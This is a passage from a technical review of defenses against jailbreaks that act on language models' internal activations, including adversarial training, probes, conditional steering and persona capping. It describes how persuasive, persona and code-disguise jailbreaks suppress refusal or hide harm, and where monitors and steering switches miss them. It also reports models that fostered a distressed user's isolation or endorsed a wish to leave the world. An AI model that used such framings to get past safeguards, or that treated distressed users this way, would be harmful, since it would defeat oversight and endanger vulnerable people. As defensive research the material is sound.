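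LAT therefore protects reliably against persuasion only if a persuasive framing shifts the activations no further than the trained bound. Developers can't solve this by choosing a very large bound. In the example, withstanding a shift of 0.9 would require a weight of 10, and the model would then refuse any request with an activation of 0.1 or more, including many harmless ones.

The assumption is less clear-cut for real activations, which contain thousands of numbers. A framing can shift them a long way in directions unrelated to refusal, and the model may still refuse. A persuasive rewrite also has more tokens than the plain request, so its effect isn't literally one vector added to the same activations. A shift that exceeds the bound takes the model outside the conditions it trained for, though the attack may still fail. Shifts within the bound aren't proven safe either, because the adversary's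 search may miss the worst one.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose their bound by training with different values and comparing the results. This is a reasonable way to balance robustness against usefulness, but it does not show how far persuasive prompts move a model's activations.

### The training procedure

The adversary finds δ by projected gradient descent, a search that moves in small steps and returns to the permitted region whenever it leaves. One round of training works as follows:

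1. Run a harmful request through the model up to the chosen layer.
2. Calculate which small change to the activations would do most to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and add it to δ.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. With a bound of 2.5, for example, (3, 4) would become (1.5, 2).
4. Repeat the previous two steps several times.
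5. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model refuses, while the harmless examples keep its other answers as they were.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, limiting the size of the perturbation separately at each layer. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. The adversary could alter the residual stream only at the prompt's token positions, because the adversary and the model were trained on different answers to that prompt.

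The training data paired each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. One language model wrote the requests, a second, more compliant model wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2 wrote the refusals. The requests needed no persuasive framing because the disturbance was meant to take the place of an attack.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes a version of LAT with a bound of 6.0, in which each round had 16 adversary steps and four weight updates. These settings may not suit another model, whose activation vectors may be much longer or shorter. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT was sensitive to the choice of data, layers and bound, and that training could become unstable.

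### The 2024 results

The main test combined LAT with refusal training and with another form of adversarial training, which disturbs the input vectors instead of later activations. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B. AutoPrompt is an earlier relative of GCG, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

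| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training, input-vector training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone made the model refuse every plain harmful request but left it more vulnerable to PAIR than before. Adding LAT lowered PAIR's success rate to about a third of its original level. General ability declined slightly, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 0.638 to 0.613.

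The table can't show how much of the improvement came from LAT, because it has no row for Llama-3 with only the other two methods. On Llama-2, those two methods alone lowered PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. PAIR succeeded on 8.9% of requests to the original Llama-3 according to StrongREJECT, but 54.0% according to HarmBench's judge.

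LAT's advantage in computation is clearer. It was mainly compared with R2D2, an adversarial training method that keeps searching for new GCG suffixes as the model learns. Compared with refusal training on Llama-2, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model, while the combination with LAT needed nine times as many. The gap in processor hours was smaller, but R2D2 still used about 36 times as many as the combination. The combination did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

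Targeting the adversary seems worthwhile. In the same experiments, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT, or slightly worse, against most attacks and much worse against prefilling and GCG, though it did less damage to general ability.

None of the six attacks was a set of persuasive prompts, though PAIR is again the closest. The researchers also tried to break the model by hand and found this relatively difficult, but one successful prompt presented a request about a weapon as curiosity from schoolwork. This example shows that an ordinary story could still get past the defense, but not how often such framings succeed.

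A separate experiment suggests that LAT can protect against inputs that developers have never seen. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five backdoors, which are harmful behaviours set off by hidden triggers, without knowing the triggers. Direct preference optimisation alone had little effect, but it worked on all five once they added LAT. However, each backdoor was a specific behaviour that somebody had trained into the model, whereas persuasion draws on the model's general readiness to help, which developers want to keep.

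Later tests of LAT on Llama-3 found weaker protection against PAIR than the original study did. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that LAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 29.9% to 20.7%. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) measured a reduction from 30% to 15%. The three teams used different requests and judges, so their exact figures are not comparable. All three found that LAT helped, but the original result seems to be at the favourable end of the range.

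### How LAT differs from circuit breakers

LAT trains the model to keep refusing when its processing of the prompt is disturbed, while RR disrupts the activations behind harmful output. When LAT works, the model gives a readable refusal, but with RR it may produce garbled text. LAT assumes that its disturbances resemble what real attacks do to the model as it reads the prompt. RR assumes that a harmful answer produces similar activations whichever prompt led to it.

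Hu and colleagues tested LAT and circuit breakers on Llama-3. An attack that tries many random variations of a prompt never succeeded against LAT but succeeded on 56% of requests against circuit breakers. PAIR succeeded on 15% of requests against LAT and 9% against circuit breakers.

A third attack, which uses a diffusion language model, succeeded on 94% of requests against LAT and 92% against circuit breakers. This type of model can fill in missing text at any position, so the attacker can start with a harmful answer and generate prompts that might naturally have led to it.

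Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects only a small region around each training prompt. Translating a request or putting it in the past tense can move it outside that region while keeping the wording natural. Persuasive jailbreaks also use natural wording, so this is a serious concern for defending against them. The attack results fit the argument, but they don't show how far each prompt moved the activations.

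### Removing the refusal direction

The search for δ accounts for most of the extra computation in LAT. Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, replaces it with a single subtraction. They compute the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, which they call the refusal feature, and subtract it from the activations on harmful requests during training. The model has to learn to refuse without its most obvious sign that a request is harmful. Because the weights change during training, they recompute the difference every four steps from 32 requests of each kind.

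This replaces the assumption about distance with one about direction, that attacks work by weakening the refusal feature. Yu and colleagues found good evidence for it in four kinds of attack, including PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks. Successful attacks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal feature, and the attacks largely stopped working when the researchers reset that feature to its usual value for harmful requests. Their claim that subtracting the feature approximates the worst possible disturbance is less well supported, because they compared it with 99 random vectors, and a proper search could find something much more damaging.

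On Llama-3, ReFAT lowered PAIR's success rate to 11.5%, compared with 20.7% for the LAT model, and used roughly a tenth as much compute. LAT did better against GCG, which succeeded 9.1% of the time against LAT and 13.3% against ReFAT. ReFAT's remaining failures often involved other languages or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest that such prompts differ too much from the plain instructions used to compute the refusal feature. Emotional prose might cause the same problem, but they did not test it.

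Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) refined this approach in a method called LATPC, described in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. They subtract only the parts of the refusal feature that stay most consistent across pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They also try to undo some of the over-refusal that the training causes. While the model is answering, they use a probe to look for requests that seem harmful but are not, and move the activations of those requests toward those of plainly harmless ones.

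LATPC lowered PAIR's success rate on Llama-3 from 62.4% to 17.0%, compared with 23.9% for ReFAT and 11.3% for targeted LAT. On Mistral, the calibration step lowered over-refusal from 83.1% to 45.0% but raised the success rate of a random-search attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama-3, the same attack became less successful after calibration. Persuasive requests could plausibly exploit this step, since they are also meant to make something harmful seem acceptable.

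The benefit for harmless requests on Llama-3 is uncertain because the paper gives two over-refusal rates for the finished model, 26.2% and 36.2%. Only 36.2% matches the reported drop of 16.1 points from 52.3%. If 36.2% is correct, LATPC refused more harmless requests than ReFAT, which refused 29.2%.

### Successors from 2026

Recent work tries to train against a wider range of attacks. Hu and colleagues used a diffusion model to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer, kept the 16 most effective, and trained the target model to refuse them while an adversary perturbed their input vectors. They dropped the norm bound on these perturbations and limited only the adversary's number of steps.

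This method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), lowered the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama-3 to 32%. Training with the same kind of disturbance but without the new prompts left it at 88%, so removing the bound was not enough and the model also needed a wider range of prompts. The attack still succeeded 77% of the time against MixAT, which adds text attacks to the disturbances. Hu and colleagues generated their training prompts with the same technique as the attack, so DAT would probably resist other natural rewordings less well than it resisted this attack. DAT also reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered, from 66.0% to 46.4%, which is close to the figure for LAT.

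Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that these adversaries leave a different gap. A targeted adversary always pushes toward a fixed harmful answer, and subtracting the refusal feature tends to produce direct compliance. But real jailbreaks can lead a model to comply in many other ways, such as through role-play or code. Their adversary has no target answer. It learns 64 vectors to add at layer 10, chosen to cause large and varied changes at layer 20.

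Chen and colleagues measure both the size and variety of the changes with the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If two vectors each cause a change of length 1, the nuclear norm is √2 (about 1.41) when the changes point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. Maximising the norm therefore makes the adversary less likely to find the same attack 64 times.

The benefit of the wider range of disturbances depended on the attack. On Llama-3, the average harmfulness score for requests disguised as code was 8.3 out of 100, compared with 19.2 for targeted LAT. The scores were much closer, at 6.3 and 7.8, against TAP, which rewrites requests in fluent language and is more relevant to persuasion. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was 19.5%, about half the rate for targeted LAT, though the training data included other prompts from OR-Bench.

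Another successor, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), aims to make both the attack and the defense more efficient. More efficient training would let developers try more disturbances, but it would not by itself make those disturbances resemble persuasion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all current forms of LAT, including theirs, explore only straight-line changes close to the original activations, and they suspect that real jailbreaks follow more complex patterns.

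## What can be changed or read while the model is answering?

Representation rerouting (RR) and latent adversarial training change a model's weights before anyone uses it. Other defenses keep the weights fixed and read or change the activations while the model processes a prompt or writes an answer. A probe only reads the activations, and the system stops the answer if they indicate harm. Steering methods change the activations, either by adding a direction such as refusal or by keeping them within a range that seems safe.

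### Probes that check every token

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With w = (1, −1) and b = −1, an activation of (4, 1) gives σ(2), or about 0.88, while (1, 1) gives σ(−1), or about 0.27. Developers choose a threshold above which the system acts.

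Zou and colleagues tested probes as an alternative to representation rerouting (RR). They trained the probes on the same harmful and harmless text used for RR, with activations from layer 16 of Mistral and the final layer of Llama-3. The probe checked every token of the model's answer, and if any token's score exceeded the threshold, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. As with RR, an attack had to succeed at every step of the answer.

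To compare the probes fairly with RR, the researchers set the threshold so that the probes refused about as many harmless WildChat conversations as RR did (6.2% on Llama-3). They then tested plain harmful requests and four attacks. On Llama-3, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network (an MLP probe), and 3.1% with RR. On Mistral, the MLP probe came closer to RR, at 14.3% against 11.2%, and did slightly better than RR against handwritten jailbreaks and the embedding attack.

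The MLP probe therefore provided most of the protection that RR did, without changing the model. However, the attacker did not know about the probe, and one who did could search for prompts that produce a harmful answer while keeping the probe's score low. The test also left out PAIR, the text-based attack that worked best against RR.

### Probes in deployed systems

By 2026, two leading companies had published results for probes on their commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes read the prompt, not the answer.

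Probes can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt because a common design averages the probe's score over all tokens. If 10 consecutive harmful tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 tokens in a prompt score −1, the average is about −0.99, and the prompt looks harmless. Averaging over every run of ten tokens and taking the highest result gives 5. A linear probe that used the overall average missed 99.1% of attacks inside long prompts, while the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, which uses a version of the highest-run method, missed 3.0%.

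Attacks framed as stories were harder to detect. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as a narrative that naturally included the harmful request. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these, compared with 8.6% of the plain attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, also missed 8.6% of the plain attacks but only 20.7% of the narratives. These results show that a story around a request can hide it from a probe that reads only the prompt, although such stories are not the same as emotional appeals. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defense.

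Anthropic's system also reads the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to monitor every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

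final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Since the probe alone doesn't refuse anything, its threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks without blocking many harmless users.

A probe that runs during an answer has to classify text before it is complete. A harmful answer may open harmlessly, but the training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag harmless openings too. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token would not count as harmful.

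The system was tested in a shadow deployment, which runs a safeguard on real traffic without affecting users. Over one month, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

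The probe's clearest benefit is that the system needed about an eighth of the computation of an earlier version, which used two separate classifiers and no probe. The earlier version flagged slightly less traffic, at 0.036%. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in it over 569,000 attempts, a higher rate than the one in 198,000 for the system with the probe, but the counts are too small to be confident that the probe made the difference.

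### Adding refusal only when a condition holds

The simplest form of activation steering adds a refusal direction v to the activation h, with a strength α:

new h = h + αv.

This makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch. Their method, CAST, computes

new h = h + f × αv,

where f is 1 if the prompt meets a condition and 0 if it does not. To check the condition, CAST compares h with a second vector c, the condition vector, in four steps:

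1. Find the projection of h onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0).
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between h and this projection. In the example, it is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6.
3. Compare the similarity with a threshold.
4. If it falls on the harmful side, add the refusal direction at the chosen layers for the rest of the answer.

Lee and colleagues derived c from 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a harmless instruction. For v, they added refusing and complying openings to the same harmless instructions. In both cases they took the direction along which the examples varied most. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, this gave layer 7 and a rule that triggers refusal when the similarity is below 0.048.

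CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate on harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, while its refusal rate on harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. On a small Qwen model, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, or reverse a condition so that a health assistant answers only health questions.

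The switch is CAST's weak point. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. The switch had been trained to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions, and that training apparently did not prepare it to classify mathematics problems. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports the opposite failure in a test of CAST for reducing toxic language. The switch often stayed off, especially on a small Gemma model, and in those cases increasing the steering strength had no effect.

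According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. A persuasive framing could exploit this by making the prompt look harmless, so that the switch stays off even when the answer becomes clearly harmful. RR and probes that read the answer could still interrupt it. Lee and colleagues' main test used harmful requests without persuasive framing, so its results don't show how often such a framing would get past the switch.

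### Pulling unusual activations back

Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), which needs no switch, comes from *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2025). Gao, Geng and colleagues analysed the activations of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on more than 30,000 prompts. The activations of plain harmful requests, which the model usually refused, clustered in one region. Successful jailbreaks moved the activations out of that region, mostly in the early and middle layers.

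To test this idea, Gao and colleagues pushed the activations of harmful requests in random directions. Without these pushes, the model refused over 99% of the requests, but the refusal rate fell sharply once the push exceeded a certain length. They call that limit the safety boundary. It resembles the norm bound in latent adversarial training, which is also based on the assumption that a model can withstand shifts up to a certain size.

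ABD tries to keep activations inside the boundary by adjusting each number x in the activation:

new x = α × tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ.

Here μ is the mean value for that layer, which Gao and colleagues calculated from 400 harmful requests. The tanh function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and flattens large ones toward 1 or −1. For example, with μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, 0.5 becomes 0.49 and 6 becomes 1.99. Gao and colleagues used an automated search to choose α, β and the layers, which were usually two or three in the first half of the model.

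The paper's abstract reports an average defense success rate of over 98%, but the results vary widely by model. Across four attacks on 50 requests, ABD blocked an average of 98% on Llama-2 and 69.5% on Vicuna-7B. On Vicuna-7B, it blocked every GCG attack, 76% of PAIR attacks and 44% of attacks from AutoDAN, which searches for more readable jailbreak prompts. Gao and colleagues had tuned ABD against a version of GCG, so this suggests that it carries over less well to fluent language. They attribute the lower rate on Vicuna to its weak safety training, which leaves the model without a clear boundary to restore.

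ABD added less than 1% to Vicuna's response time and did not lower the average quality of its answers. A rival defense, which asks the model to analyse the user's intention before answering, blocked all four attacks on both models, but it nearly doubled Vicuna's response time and lowered the quality score from 3.28 to 2.69 out of 5. An extension of *TraceRouter* is more selective than ABD. It identifies the parts of the activations that carry harmful content between layers and shifts only those toward values typical of safe text.

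### The assistant axis and distressed users

Persuasion and emotion can also affect which character the model plays. Developers train models to act as a helpful assistant, but a model can imitate many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while three open models (27 to 70 billion parameters) played 275 roles. They subtracted the average activation for these roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, measures how closely the model keeps to its usual character.

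Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among the main causes. All three tested models drifted, whichever language model played the user.

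In a separate experiment, the further a model had moved from the assistant end in one turn, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the next, although the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An emotional jailbreak might work partly by moving the model out of its usual character. Lu and colleagues did not test this directly, because their harmful questions contained no emotional appeal.

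Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum value along the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum value allowed along it. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 2. An activation of (4, 3) has a value of 4 along v, which is above the minimum, so it stays the same. An activation of (0.5, 3) has a value of 0.5, so capping adds 1.5 and it becomes (2, 3). Capping does nothing while the model behaves normally, and when the model drifts, it raises the activation only as far as the minimum. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded, and capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

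Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. This is a good trade, but the jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so many still work. The researchers also chose the layers and τ by comparing results on these same tests, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

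The evidence on distressed users comes from individual conversations. In one, a simulated user became increasingly isolated, and Qwen promised to be a permanent companion without encouraging contact with anyone else. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind and missed a mental health emergency. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping, both models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama identified signs of serious distress.

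These cases suggest that a defense can make a model safer for distressed users without making it refuse to talk to them. They don't show how often capping helps, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible. The tests also didn't include real users, reasoning models or leading commercial models.

### How these methods compare with retraining

Developers can turn a probe or a steering method off, or change its strength, without retraining the model. They could apply a strict threshold to a public chatbot and a looser one to a service for security researchers. Correcting an error this way is also quicker than retraining. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and that most of that time is spent searching for a threshold.

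Probes and steering need access to the model's activations. A company that runs its own model has that access, but a customer who only sends prompts and receives text does not. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the probe or the steering. Representation rerouting (RR) and latent adversarial training are harder to avoid because they change the weights, although a determined user could retrain the model.

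The results also depend on the threshold. CAST picks the one that maximises the F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms, on training data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In real use, harmful requests are rare. If Hermes 2 Pro with CAST received a million requests and one in 1,000 was harmful, then at its test rates it would refuse 833 of the 1,000 harmful requests and about 24,000 harmless ones.

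Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their threshold. *PatchBench* (2026) similarly chose the steering strength that produced the most refusals without badly damaging the meaning of the model's answers. A developer who tunes these settings on calm, simple prompts can't assume they will suit long or emotional ones.

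## What does persuasion change inside the model?

When a persuasive prompt succeeds, the model may have represented the request as harmful but failed to refuse it, or the framing may have led the model to represent the request as harmless. The difference matters most for defenses that read only the prompt. To tell these failures apart, researchers had to separate the model's internal signal for harmfulness from its signal for refusal, which usually occur together.

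### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A chat model receives each user message inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the message to mark the start of the model's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token. Both can carry information about the whole request, because each token's activation draws on all the tokens before it.

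Removing the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2-7B. This suggests that much of the models' tendency to refuse develops only after the request has ended.

Requests that the model handles correctly can't show what each position encodes, because the harmful ones are also the refused ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations of correctly handled harmful requests and of correctly handled harmless ones. They then scored each mistake by its cosine similarity to the two averages:

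score = cos(activation, harmful average) − cos(activation, harmless average).

If an activation's similarity is 0.7 to the harmful group and 0.4 to the harmless group, its score is 0.3, and it is closer to the harmful group. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests mostly fell in the harmful group, and refused harmless requests mostly fell in the harmless group. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

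Taking the difference of means at the end of the instruction therefore gives the harmfulness direction, and taking it at the end of the template gives the refusal direction. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were almost at right angles.

Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests could make a model refuse them. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2. Since both directions can cause refusals, this experiment alone doesn't show that they represent different things.

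A second experiment separates the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction more convincingly. After each request, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that represents the request as harmful should answer "Certainly", while one that merely tends to refuse should answer "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

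The harmfulness direction also varies more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction does. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A defense that uses a single harmfulness direction may therefore work better for some harms than for others.

All this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues present it as proof that the two signals can be separated, but accept that a model may also encode them in overlapping ways.

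### Does persuasion hide the harm or only silence the refusal?

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals on prompts that had successfully jailbroken the models. Optimised suffixes and handwritten jailbreak templates generally weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the model still represented the request as clearly harmful. Persuasive rewrites based on Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy sometimes moved the request to the harmless side of the harmfulness score.

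Zhao and colleagues don't directly report how often this happened, but their test of a detector called Latent Guard gives a rough estimate. Latent Guard averages the harmfulness score at the last instruction token over all layers and flags the request if the average is positive. Of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken each model, it flagged 41.6% for Llama 2, 65.0% for Llama-3 and 75.0% for Qwen2. The models thus represented between 25% and 58% of these prompts as harmless. These shares are approximate because, as Zhao and colleagues admit, the right boundary may not be exactly zero.

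Like persuasion, template attacks could hide harm. Latent Guard flagged every successful template attack on the two Llama models but only 53.5% of those on Qwen2. The same framing may therefore leave the harmfulness signal intact in one model and remove it in another.

Latent Guard still caught far more persuasive prompts than Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, which flagged 0%, 6.8% and 17.8% of them. Zhao and colleagues also attacked the weights by fine-tuning models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

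In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues studied seven jailbreak methods on five models, using probes trained to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. They report that successful jailbreaks generally shift a model's activations toward the safe group, strengthen the components that promote agreement, and weaken those that promote refusal. On this account, jailbreaks usually work by making the model represent harmful prompts as safe.

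The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Models refuse most plain harmful prompts and answer most safe ones, so a probe trained to separate harmful prompts from safe ones may partly learn to detect refusal. It would then classify a jailbreak prompt as safe even if the jailbreak had only suppressed refusal. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier studies that measured activations only at the final template token.

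### What happens once the answer begins

A model that fails to register the harm in a prompt may still register it in its own answer. *HARC*, a July 2026 paper from Microsoft, Tsinghua University and Southeast University, looked for both signals in the answer as well as the prompt. Chua, Wu and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers. To obtain the harmful ones, they removed the refusal direction so that the model would comply. They then computed two more directions:

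answer harmfulness = average for harmful answers − average for harmless answers

answer refusal = average for refusals − average for harmful answers.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in later layers. The researchers therefore compared three attacks mainly at layer 27: DAN, which tells the model to play a persona without rules; PAIR, the automated rewriting attack from earlier tests; and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task. The table shows how successful attacks changed each signal.

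| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Active | Suppressed | Return strongly |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Suppressed | Active | Return strongly |
| CodeAttack (code disguise) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Return weakly |

With DAN and PAIR, the model's activations during the answer resembled those during ordinary harmful answers. Chua and colleagues argue that the model detects the harm too late, because it is already committed to complying.

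The PAIR result is puzzling because the attacks succeeded even though an active refusal direction at the end of the prompt should have made refusal likely. It also conflicts with the paper's statement elsewhere that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt. Perhaps an active refusal direction isn't enough to cause a refusal when the harmfulness signal indicates that the request is harmless.

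The pattern was less clear on Qwen-2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts kept moderate to high values on both directions. CodeAttack prompts again looked much like harmless ones. The researchers found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in the answers of all five model families they examined, but the separation in the prompt varied between families.

Chua and colleagues tested their defense on PAP but did not measure these signals for it. PAIR is the closest substitute, and its effect on harmfulness agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for some persuasive prompts. Chua and colleagues suspect that PAIR hides the harm by making a request resemble educational content. An expert endorsement or a logical appeal could plausibly do the same. A plea from someone in distress may work differently, because it need not make the request look more educational.

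### Three ways to fail, and which defenses could help

Together, the two studies suggest three ways a framing can jailbreak a model. They differ in where, if anywhere, the model still represents the harm, which determines what each defense can act on.

Sometimes, as with DAN, the model represents the request as harmful but the framing suppresses its refusal. All three kinds of defense could help. Latent adversarial training (LAT) prepares the model for this situation, and ReFAT is an even closer match because, according to Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the feature it subtracts mostly tracks refusal. Conditional steering can detect the harm in the prompt and add the missing refusal, provided its switch responds to harmfulness rather than refusal. Representation rerouting (RR) can still disrupt the answer if the model starts one.

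In other cases, the model represents the request as harmless but its answer as harmful. PAIR is the main example, and some persuasive prompts probably have the same effect. RR and probes that read the answer work best here, while a steering switch that checks only the prompt will stay off. LAT can help if its adversary has learned to weaken the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal. But if the framing removes the harmfulness signal completely, the model can't refuse the request without also refusing harmless ones that it represents in the same way.

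Attacks that hide the harm in both the prompt and the answer are the hardest to stop. CodeAttack comes closest to doing this, although on Llama its answers still differed somewhat from harmless ones. When both are disguised, steering has no reliable signal to trigger it. LAT helps only if its disturbances happen to resemble the disguise, and RR helps only if the answer's activations still resemble those of RR's harmful training text. A defense outside the model, such as Zeng and colleagues' summariser, may do better.

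Persuasive jailbreaks probably fall into the first two groups more often than the third. Dangerous instructions usually appear in plain language in the answer, however the user justified the request, so RR or an output probe has something to detect. This is an inference from how PAIR behaves, since neither study followed persuasive prompts from the taxonomy through to the answer.

### Tying refusal to harmfulness

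Chua and colleagues used this analysis to build a defense, also called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). They wanted any sign of harm in the prompt or the answer to activate refusal as well. Like RR, the method trains low-rank adapters.

For each prompt, the method takes the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, p_harm. It does the same for the last template token and the refusal direction, p_ref. The loss on a harmful prompt is

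max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is the margin that both values should reach. Chua and colleagues set it to 0.5. Suppose a rewritten request gives p_harm = −0.1 and p_ref = 0.3, so that the model represents it as slightly harmless but has some tendency to refuse. The two terms are 0.6 and 0.2, and the loss is 0.8. Training pushes both values up until each reaches 0.5, where the loss becomes zero. This is a hinge loss, which stops pushing once an example is good enough.

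On a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes any positive value down to zero. With the same two values, the loss would be 0.3, all of it from p_ref, the unwanted tendency to refuse. The method applies the same pair of losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the two answer directions.

The training objective has two more terms. One rewards the model for explicitly refusing harmful requests. The other keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, and has ten times the weight of any other term.

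The method works at the layers where harmfulness and refusal are most separate but each concept still looks similar in the prompt and the answer. It scores each layer by

The separation of harm and refusal, and their consistency from prompt to answer, can be combined in one product: (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the answer) × |cos(prompt harm, answer harm)| × |cos(prompt refusal, answer refusal)|. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the harm and refusal vectors are perpendicular in both the prompt and the answer, and each vector lies along the same line in both.

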